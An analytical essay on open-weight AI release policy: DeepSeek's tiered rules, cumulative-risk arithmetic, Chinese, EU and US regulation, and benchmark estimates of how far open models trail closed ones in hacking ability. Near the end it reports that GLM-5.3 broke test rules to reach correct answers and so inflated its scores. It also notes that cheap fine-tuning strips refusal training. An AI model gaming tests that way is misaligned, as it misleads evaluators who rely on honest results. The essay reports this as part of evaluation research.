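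OpenAI's thresholds also depend partly on what its rivals do. In its 2025 framework, the company reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm that the overall danger had changed, judge that relaxing its requirements would not add meaningfully to that danger, and announce the decision publicly.

In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added safety cases, which are structured arguments that use evidence to show that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It also added reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. A safety case requires the people who want to proceed to explain why the tests used were good enough, what could still go wrong and why the safeguards would hold, while a threshold shows only whether the model passed a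 line on some test. DeepSeek's safety margin for L3 weights could develop into something similar to a safety case, but only if its staff write down the reasoning as well as the conclusion. 刘 reports that OpenAI also paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision that critics later cited in a public statement calling it unsafe. Ma reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December that American developers should pause only as part of a global move that includes China.

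Anthropic still delays work voluntarily. 刘 reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to gain time for safety measures. But outsiders can no longer cite a written promise when asking why the company has not paused. DeepSeek, which previously had no written promise, has now made one, but it covers only the release of weights. DeepSeek could train an L3 model, use it internally and sell access to it without breaking that promise.

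### Why a relative rule makes sense for one release

The case for a relative rule rests on marginal risk, which a formula makes precise. Let S be the set of models and tools that are already available, R(S) the expected harm from their misuse, and m the new model. Then:

Marginal risk of m = R(S with m) − R(S)

If S already contains a model that hacks equally well and is just as easy to obtain and use, a criminal gains almost nothing from m. Withholding m would deprive honest users of a better tool and protect hardly anyone. L1 rests on this reasoning, which is sound for a single decision. Even if R(S) is very high, the developer of m can't lower it by keeping m private.

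A model's score on a danger test does not fully capture this difference, though. A model can be weaker than the strongest open-weight model and still add to the risk because it is cheaper, faster or easier to fine-tune. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, needs a cluster of chips. A model with nine-tenths of its hacking skill that ran on a single graphics card would be available to many more people and would leave fewer traces with companies that rent out hardware, yet its test score would put it in L1. DeepSeek says that it considers resources and deployment as well as ability, so its experts could catch such a case, but not from the tier alone.

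A closed model's ability belongs in S only to the extent that misusers can reach it. If vetting and classifiers restrict access to the model that is best at hacking, publishing the weights of an equally good one adds a great deal of risk. DeepSeek's strictest tier, L3, takes this into account by making a model harder to publish once it matches the leading closed model. But that threshold rises whenever a closed laboratory improves its product, so an open-weight developer may then face a looser rule even though misusers have gained no new access.

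### How the baseline can climb

Özcan and colleagues, as well as OpenAI's own researchers, warned that small permitted increases can add up. They can also do more damage than test scores suggest.

In a hypothetical attack, ten steps must all succeed. With the strongest open-weight model, a novice completes each step 60% of the time, so the whole attack succeeds 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). Every developer follows the same rule, which permits publishing a model if its success rate per step is at most 8 percentage points above that of the strongest model already available. Four companies then publish in turn.

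| Release | Success at each step | Success at all ten | Added by this release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 0.6% | |
| Company A | 68% | 2.1% | 1.5 points |
| Company B | 76% | 6.4% | 4.3 points |
| Company C | 84% | 17.5% | 11.1 points |
| Company D | 92% | 43.4% | 25.9 points |

Each company passes the same test by the same amount, but together they make a successful attack about seventy times more likely. The last permitted step does more harm than the first three combined. A fixed limit of 10% on the chance that the complete attack succeeds would have stopped Company C.

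Real attacks do not consist of ten equal and independent steps, and some have one bottleneck that no model removes. But many require a long series of steps to succeed, and for those attacks a constant tolerance on single-step tests allows larger and larger increases in harm. A developer could partly correct for this by testing complete attacks instead of separate skills, as the British institute does with its simulated networks, but the baseline would still rise with each release.

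Models in DeepSeek's L1 cannot raise the baseline on their own, however many companies publish them, because they are strictly weaker than the strongest open-weight model. The baseline rises through L2 and L3 models that developers approve, and through releases by companies that follow no such rule. Once one of these developers publishes a stronger model, everyone else can publish models up to the new level under the ordinary procedure.

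This also gives companies a reason to wait for someone else to go first. A developer with a model in L2 could withhold its weights until a less careful rival releases a stronger model, then publish them without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. Even if every company acted in good faith, the weakest rule in the industry would determine how much the others could release.

### Whether the red lines hold

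DeepSeek addresses part of this argument well by adding a red-line analysis of the absolute level of risk for L2 and L3. In the example, a red line at 10% would stop Company C even though its model adds no more to the test score than either of the two before it. 程 also reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates must include severity, likelihood, uncertainty and its sources, marginal contribution and cumulative contribution. Recording the cumulative contribution should let the people who approve each release see the gradual climb.

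The reply is weakest for L1. A rival might ignore the red line and publish Company D's model, which gives a 43.4% chance of completing the attack. If DeepSeek's next model then gave a 35% chance, it would be far beyond the 10% red line but weaker than the strongest open-weight model, so it would fall in L1 and need no red-line analysis. The general clause against unacceptable risk would still apply, and a cautious committee might invoke it. DeepSeek could close the gap by requiring a red-line analysis for every open-weight candidate above some fixed level of capability, whatever its rivals have done.

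Closing the gap in the present rule would generally do little to hinder the strongest attackers, since the more dangerous model is already public. But another model with nearly the same ability can still help people who could not run the first one. A shared refusal to publish beyond the red line also makes it easier to treat the rival as an exception. If every company accepts each breach as the new normal, the line restrains only the company that would cross it first.

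Open weights also help defenders, and DeepSeek considers this in its decisions. A security team can use them to search its code for flaws without showing that code to a vendor, and can build new safety tools on them. Each increase in the baseline therefore helps both attackers and defenders. This weakens the ratchet argument more for hacking, where defenders can fix the flaws they find, than for biological weapons, where there is no comparable way to protect a population. That difference is another reason to judge each of the four areas separately rather than set a single tolerance for all of them.

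Fixed limits also have problems. Experts must set them before anyone has seen the harm, and a test that seemed demanding last year may be too easy today. A company that sets its own limit can change it. Relative comparisons are at least concrete, because a company can run the same test on two models on the same day. A sensible rule probably needs both, as DeepSeek's has, but the fixed limit offers more protection if the company applies it first than if it does so only after a model fails the relative test.

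### What outsiders can check

Under DeepSeek's policy, each new model must come with a model card, a public description of the model and its testing. According to 程, the card will list the risk areas DeepSeek assessed, summarise the results, including any external tests, and give the reasons for the release. Outsiders can check whether the card includes these statements and repeat the tests on any weights DeepSeek publishes. If DeepSeek says a model is weaker than the open-weight model that is best at hacking and independent testers find the opposite, the disagreement will be public.

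Outsiders will have far more trouble checking a decision that depends on private judgements. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full safety-margin analysis for L3 models. Without numerical limits, two honest experts could also disagree about whether the same results show a sufficient margin. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon might help someone build one. DeepSeek could still let an outside evaluator read the analysis in confidence and publish only the verdict.

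The public also cannot easily tell when a rule has worked. If DeepSeek keeps a model's weights private, outsiders may not know whether it did so because of the red line, to protect sales or because the model was disappointing. Publishing the tier of each hosted model would help, because people could then see which ones the company had held back and why. The closed laboratories are no easier to check, because their safety cases and internal reviews mostly concern models that outsiders can test only through a service with safeguards, if at all.

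Liu doubts whether companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. For DeepSeek, that conflict will be sharpest when it has a model that matches the best closed systems, because publishing that model's weights would win it the most users but is also what its policy makes hardest.

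## Laws and government policy on open weights

A government could make a developer's promise legally binding. China, the European Union and the United States each have some power over open-weight models. None of them bans publishing weights as such, but they differ in what they ask of a developer before publication.

### China's 2023 rules cover services

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. Providers are responsible for what their models produce. They must exclude content the state prohibits, protect users' personal information, and act against users who break the law. Providers of services that could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

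A model file on Hugging Face is not a service of this kind, and the measures exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. If a Shanghai company downloads Kimi's weights and opens a public chatbot, that company has the duties, but a German company that does the same for German customers has none.

The measures also do little to address weapons or hacking. Özcan and colleagues note that the measures focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to the problems of advanced models, such as testing for unexpected behaviour. The measures therefore leave developers almost entirely free to decide whether to publish a model that can write exploits.

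### Xi Jinping's speech

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them, although some observers took the speech as a final decision in favour of open weights. Webster notes that the second of Xi's four points called for risk awareness, security and controllability, and that the speech ended with a call for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source also dates from a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed.

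Chinese legal scholars have proposed ways to do so. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes three tiers that Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested in May at a roundtable convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would face a security assessment and real export controls, and developers would in principle not publish technology that bears on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, including any that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the tiered approach to the public.

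### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Companies may not export technologies on the catalogue's prohibited list, and they need a licence to export those on its restricted list. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. The prohibited list also includes core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026).

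Whether a restricted model needs a licence depends on how it reaches people abroad.

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a paid connection to the developer's servers | Not an export |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export |
| From the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
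| As an open-source release | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Installed on other servers abroad | Export, with an ordinary licence |

Technology that is already public, through an open-source release or an academic paper, falls outside the controls.

The draft therefore covers downloadable weights, since a release that needs an automatic licence must count as an export. An automatic licence is a very low barrier for a restricted technology. The commerce ministry describes the procedure as basically export on declaration, so the state learns of a release but hardly delays it.

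The prohibited list could matter much more, because developers cannot get a license to export a technology on it. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the exploit-writing tasks in Moonshot's own test. If "malicious code generation" covers any general model that can write working attack code, Moonshot could not legally have published K3.1 Pro under the final rules. If the term covers only systems built to produce malware and keep altering it, the ban would affect hardly any general-purpose models.

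The narrower reading seems more likely. 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) quotes the ministry as calling the scope precise and limited, with specific technical criteria for most of the listed technologies. A ban on every model that can write an exploit would cover most of China's best coding models, which doesn't fit the ministry's assurance that most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

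The exclusion for public technology is also ambiguous. It clearly covers a file that anyone can already download, but a company might argue that it also covers a new model whose abilities match those of a published one. If that argument were accepted, each release would loosen the rule for the next, as happens with developers' own relative rules.

### What the interim registration has shown

Public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November, but companies had to start registering immediately before exporting any listed technology, and must do so until the final catalogue comes into force. 第一财经's *对拟增列的技术实施出口前登记管理的主要考虑和具体要求是什么？* (2026) gives the ministry's conditions, which include licensing Chinese technology for use abroad. Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

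DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, less than a week after the announcement. MiniMax's registration covers some recent and forthcoming models, for both open-source release and overseas licensing, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). The new procedure concerns the transfer of the underlying technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). People abroad already used both companies' models, so some English-language headlines were misleading when they called registration state approval for global use. Companies that register tell the ministry what they plan to export, but nothing in the ministry's account suggests that anyone tests the models for dangerous abilities first.

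Moonshot announced its cut to K3.1 Pro's hacking ability on 24 October, eight days after the draft appeared. The draft may have influenced that decision, though Moonshot would have had to prepare its comparison of two trained versions well before the announcement. The interim rules did not stop the release of an open-weight model that matched Claude Mythos 5 in British tests.

### Whether China will clamp down

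China's government can stop its companies from publishing weights, by law or informal pressure, and it has discussed doing so. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to the article, officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences.

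Hacking is the most plausible reason for Beijing to clamp down on open models. Attackers can use a Chinese model against Chinese hospitals and power stations as easily as against American ones. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told the South China Morning Post (Shen, 2026) that China may come to find models with Mythos-like abilities too dangerous to release, especially in open form. Webster also thinks a cyber threat could prompt restrictions, but wrote in August that it evidently hadn't been enough so far, citing a US and UK assessment that Chinese models were significantly behind in offensive abilities. K3.1 Pro has since closed much of that gap, so the releases Beijing has allowed are a weaker guide to what it will allow next.

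Webster is less persuaded that the Communist Party will restrict open weights for fear that dissidents will use them. Running the strongest models at full capacity takes millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone who used one to reach large numbers of people in China would have to go through platforms that check identities and monitor posts for dissent.

The main argument against a clampdown is that openness benefits China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the country has only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets companies elsewhere run the models on their own machines, and it lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to the best Chinese models. Openness also wins customers who would distrust a Chinese server. A director at Z.ai said that in the American market "people just don't accept your API", meaning a paid connection to the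 company's own servers. Openness also helps China diplomatically, because 29 countries joined a new AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai in July, and free models are much of what China can offer them.

Cheung and Wang give two further arguments that I would not lean on heavily.

The first argument for publishing weights is that the government, banks and the army need to run models offline on secret data. A private licence would also meet that need, so it doesn't justify letting anyone download the weights. The second is from an engineer at Z.ai, who thinks publication changes little because few people have the chips to run the largest models, and the United States, which has the chips, already has better models. But an attacker can rent chips or use any company that hosts the weights.

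A narrow limit on the most dangerous abilities looks more likely than a general ban. Both the scholars' proposals and the October draft take this form, which would preserve most of the benefits of openness. How restrictive the limit is would depend on the technical criteria the ministries set.

### The European Union's exemption and its limit

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its basic rules require developers to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. DeepSeek's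 MIT licence meets that condition. Models in the G7's lowest grade, Weights Available AI, don't qualify because their licences exclude certain users or purposes.

A model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

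Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, so a model of its size would cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion by 2025. The most capable open-weight models therefore probably exceed the threshold, and the exemption mainly helps developers of smaller models. A developer can try to convince the European Commission that a model above the threshold does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one.

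Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with adversarial attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary guide from July 2025, sets out how to do this. A company that signs it commits to writing a safety framework, deciding in advance which risks are acceptable, and sending the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. DeepSeek's December policy lists nearly the same four.

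The Code calls for safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them, including fine-tuning, and what counts as adequate depends on how the developer releases the model. Read strictly, this is very demanding for open weights, because fine-tuning removes refusal training so cheaply. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code also accounts for the difficulty of monitoring a published model by emphasising pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to later users. The duty to protect the weights from theft ends once the developer has published them.

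Mistral signed the Code, but Meta refused. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no leading Chinese developer. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The law covers foreign developers too, and offering a model for download counts as putting it on the market. But a fine would be much harder to collect from a company in Hangzhou with no European office than from Mistral.

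The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. If the weights have already been published, such an order can do little more than remove the official download page.

These duties mostly don't apply to people who modify a published model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model normally becomes responsible as its provider only if they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model of K3.1 Pro's size on 300 million tokens would take roughly 1/18,000 of that amount, even if the original training had only just reached the systemic-risk threshold. Someone who removes a model's refusals and reposts it may break other laws, but these duties don't apply to them.

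### No federal limit in the United States

Federal AI law does not restrict which weights American developers can publish. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of advanced models to report to the government, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Özcan and colleagues write that only voluntary guidance from NIST remains.

The US government came closest to controlling weights in the last days of the Biden administration. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world. It exempted published weights because officials judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the threat, Caixin Global (2025) reported. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before it was to take effect, and Cheung and Wang found in August 2026 that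 nothing had replaced it.

The export controls that the government imposed in June 2026 covered two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and no published weights.

The US government has responded to Chinese open-weight models with testing and with rules for its own offices. CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot published the weights, but they had no power to delay the release. An October 2026 order against DeepSeek applies only to federal agencies. Private companies and individuals can still download and run DeepSeek's weights, and the order does not affect what DeepSeek publishes.

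### The dispute of July 2026

Cheung and Wang report that by July the debate in Washington had turned to banning open-weight models by country of origin or requiring labels that disclose it. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei stressed that developers cannot revoke access to published weights. OpenAI took a milder position, saying that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and asking for a national framework for testing new models quickly. It did not explain how open models would fit into that framework.

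David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, and other critics warned of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape safety rules so that smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

Both sides have money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their income by selling access to closed models, so they lose revenue when customers switch to cheap open-weight models. OpenAI has published weights itself, but gpt-oss is not its main product. Startups that build on free weights, companies that rent out the hardware to run them, and investors in both would lose from restrictions. University researchers have less to gain financially, but they also depend on free access.

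Amodei's commercial interest doesn't make his point about revocation wrong, and Chinese legal scholars who don't share that interest have raised the same concern. His interest matters more in choosing a remedy. Requiring every open-weight developer to repeat OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning tests would favour companies with OpenAI's budget, while many more could afford the cheaper tests that the Swiss developers ran on Apertus. A ban by country of origin would remove the closed laboratories' strongest low-priced competitors, whether or not their models were dangerous.

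The administration's position was unsettled. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios pointed out that there were no detailed safety standards for American models yet. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called Chinese distillation of American models a form of intellectual property theft. Advocates of open models feared that this approach would also restrict models whose developers had copied nothing.

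The two laboratories agreed less on state law. Anthropic backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a later version without those provisions.

### One lawful publication is enough

Moonshot put K3.1 Pro's weights on Hugging Face in November, and people in Europe, America and China could download them at the same time. The European Commission might later find Moonshot's risk assessment inadequate and have the page taken down, and Congress might ban Chinese models outright. Companies with something to lose would then probably stop using the model. A criminal who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them, and could get another copy from any country where they remained legal.

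Only the government with authority over a developer can act before the developer releases a model's weights. For Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, that government is China's, so its limits on releases by Chinese companies will do more to determine which weights Americans and Europeans can download than anything the US or the EU does afterwards. The US government has that authority over OpenAI, but OpenAI could publish gpt-oss without asking any government.

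## Measuring how far open-weight models trail

A closed laboratory's safeguards keep a capability from the public only until someone releases an open-weight model with the same capability. Estimates of this lag range from about two months to about ten, and several give different figures for the same model. The estimates differ mostly because people choose different tests and dates.

### Lag as a difference between dates

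Suppose an open-weight model comes out on date D and scores S on some test. Its lag on that test is:

lag = D − T

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures open models on the Artificial Analysis index by finding the release date of the first closed model that matched or exceeded each one's score.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On the UK AI Security Institute's short hacking tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. In *Import AI 465*, Clark puts this lag at 4.3 months. On the institute's cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of just under seven months.

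The greater difficulty of the ranges can't by itself explain why GLM-5.2's lag differs between them and short tasks, because a model equal to Opus 4.6 in every respect would match it on harder tests too. Either GLM-5.2 is weaker at something that ranges require and short tasks don't, such as keeping to a plan for hours, or one of the measurements is inaccurate.

The measured lag also depends on which dates are compared. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an Artificial Analysis index built for comparing models over time and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled Claude Fable 5.1, which was released on 1 September. Moonshot opened its hosted service 52 days after that release and published the weights after 64 days, so it took 64 days to catch up with a downloadable model. No better open-weight model was available by 3 December, when the best one matched the ability of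 a model released 93 days earlier.

By the same method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. These figures show no steady decline in the lag.

An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much weaker, if closed models have just made a jump. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the main Artificial Analysis index, the same as GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5, released a week before GLM-5.2, scored 60.

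### The British study of July 2026

UK AISI's July study was its first public estimate of the gap in hacking ability. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking ciphers. It rated 18 of the tasks as suitable for a technical person without security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

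GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. The institute repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed ones.

The longer test was a range called "The Last Ones", in which the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to move through the rest. No one tries to stop it, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Each model had ten runs, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

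GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking even when it was released.

The institute concluded that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The new range describes GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that was best at hacking at the time, rather than open-weight models in general. Sonnet 4.5 beat V4-Pro on the network test, so the formula gives V4-Pro a lag of at least seven months on that test.

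The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of the whole attack. The matching closed models were from February or earlier, so the institute could not predict from the study whether open-weight models would reproduce the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

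The open models were cheaper to run. At list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. An attacker could therefore make about 70 runs on the network with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs only help if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, and it did not come close to succeeding on the full network.

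### Kimi K3 against the American frontier

Kimi K3, released in July, scored close to the best closed models on general tests but much lower on hacking tests. The joint British and American assessment used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. A model earns points for each stage it reaches, from making the program crash to taking control of it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports average scores of 76.2% for the leading American models, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Because the test gives partial credit, K3 could have scored 32.2% without completing any exploit.

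The testers switched off the American companies' service-level safeguards, so the test compared the models' abilities. Small differences on ExploitBench mean little. Earlier in July, CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, three points below its score in the joint assessment, perhaps because the settings differed. But a 44-point gap is far too large to explain that way.

UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

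Repeated attempts would narrow that difference. If K3's true success rate is 10% and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), about the same as one attempt by the best closed models. The 10% figure is a poor estimate, though, because it comes from one success in ten attempts.

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, found a similar pattern. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a scenario in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had often got through the early stages but never completed a scenario. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on this test. Closed models began to solve scenarios in early 2026, roughly four to seven months before K3 did. On FrontierCyber, which tests whether models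 can find new flaws in real software, K3 made progress but did not solve any tasks.

Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long operations than to a lack of security knowledge. Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to well-known benchmarks, which somewhat weakened its broader ability. The Decoder suggests that K3 trails because it learned partly from Claude's answers, which rarely include advanced hacking.

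### How CAISI reached eight months for DeepSeek V4

In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months. CAISI's figure depends on item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers developed to compare students and questions.

The method gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

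pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of completing it. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values whose predicted probabilities best match the recorded successes and failures. Models do not all need to take the same tests, as long as their tests overlap enough.

The odds of success are p / (1 − p), which under this formula equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and only the difference in ability remains. CAISI expresses that difference on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players:

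odds for model A ÷ odds for model B = 10^((rating of A − rating of B) / 400)

A lead of 400 points therefore means ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so the stronger model's are 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. The Decoder describes the lead as a tenfold jump in probability, but that can't be right for this task, since ten times 50% is more than 100%.

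CAISI rated V4 Pro at 800, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means its odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time.

To estimate the lag in months, CAISI plots ratings against release dates and draws one straight line through the record-setting American models and another through the record-setting Chinese models. It then measures how far apart in time the lines are. Comparing models directly gives the same result, since V4's rating was close to that of GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

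The American frontier rose by roughly 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month. The stated margin of error on V4's rating is 28 points, about half a month of progress, which is much too small to explain why one estimate is two months and the other is eight. The choice of tests explains the difference better, as a comparison with Opus 4.6 shows.

| CAISI test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
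|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 44% | 60% |
| Abstract reasoning (semi-private test) | 46% | 63% |
| Fixing reported software bugs | 74% | 79% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% |
| Olympiad and research science | 74% | 72% |
| Three mathematics competitions | 96–97% | 92–95% |

V4 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 in mathematics and on one science test, and much worse in the first three rows. CAISI gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 would look only a couple of months behind if mathematics counted for more, and further behind than it does now if hacking counted for more.

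This mixed record also fits poorly with the formula, which assumes that one number can describe a model's ability on every kind of task. Eight months is better understood as an average over subjects with very different lags. The hacking lag by itself is more relevant to someone worried about attacks on hospitals, but CAISI's hacking score for V4 is less certain than its other scores because it was estimated from only part of the test.

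Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, though not to CAISI in particular. They argue against using a single set of benchmarks for models of every period, because each benchmark suits the models of its era. A test written for the models of 2024 may be too easy to separate those of 2026. Item response theory reduces this problem by linking old and new tests through the models that took both, but a nearly perfect score still gives little information about a model's ability. V4 and the two large American models all scored above 90% on CAISI's mathematics tests.

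Outsiders also can't repeat the private tests, and CAISI belongs to a government that would like American models to be ahead. But CAISI settled on its tests before it had the results, while DeepSeek chose which results to publish. I would trust CAISI's estimate more as a measure of general ability, but it covers much more than dangerous skills.

### Estimates since September

The newest estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, is for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August. Lee and Barry (2026) rank it as the best open-weight model on an index that combines several hacking tests, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

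GLM-5.3 looks stronger on other tests. Z.ai reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software. If no earlier closed model had scored as high, GLM-5.3 would have no lag on that test. But Fable 5's classifiers may have lowered its score. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. Z.ai also reported that the model had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old.

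Fasano and colleagues put GLM-5.3 in the same class as Claude Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. Mythos Preview was about four months older, which suggests a shorter lag than Epoch's estimate. However, building exploits is one skill, and Epoch's index includes others.

GLM-5.3's scores also need checking for cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular found the model could carry out multi-stage attacks but also broke its instructions in separate tests. An automatic grader counts a correct answer as a success even if the model broke the rules to get it. Removing those answers would lower the model's score and lengthen its measured lag. A real attacker wouldn't care about the rules, but couldn't use a shortcut that exists only in the test.

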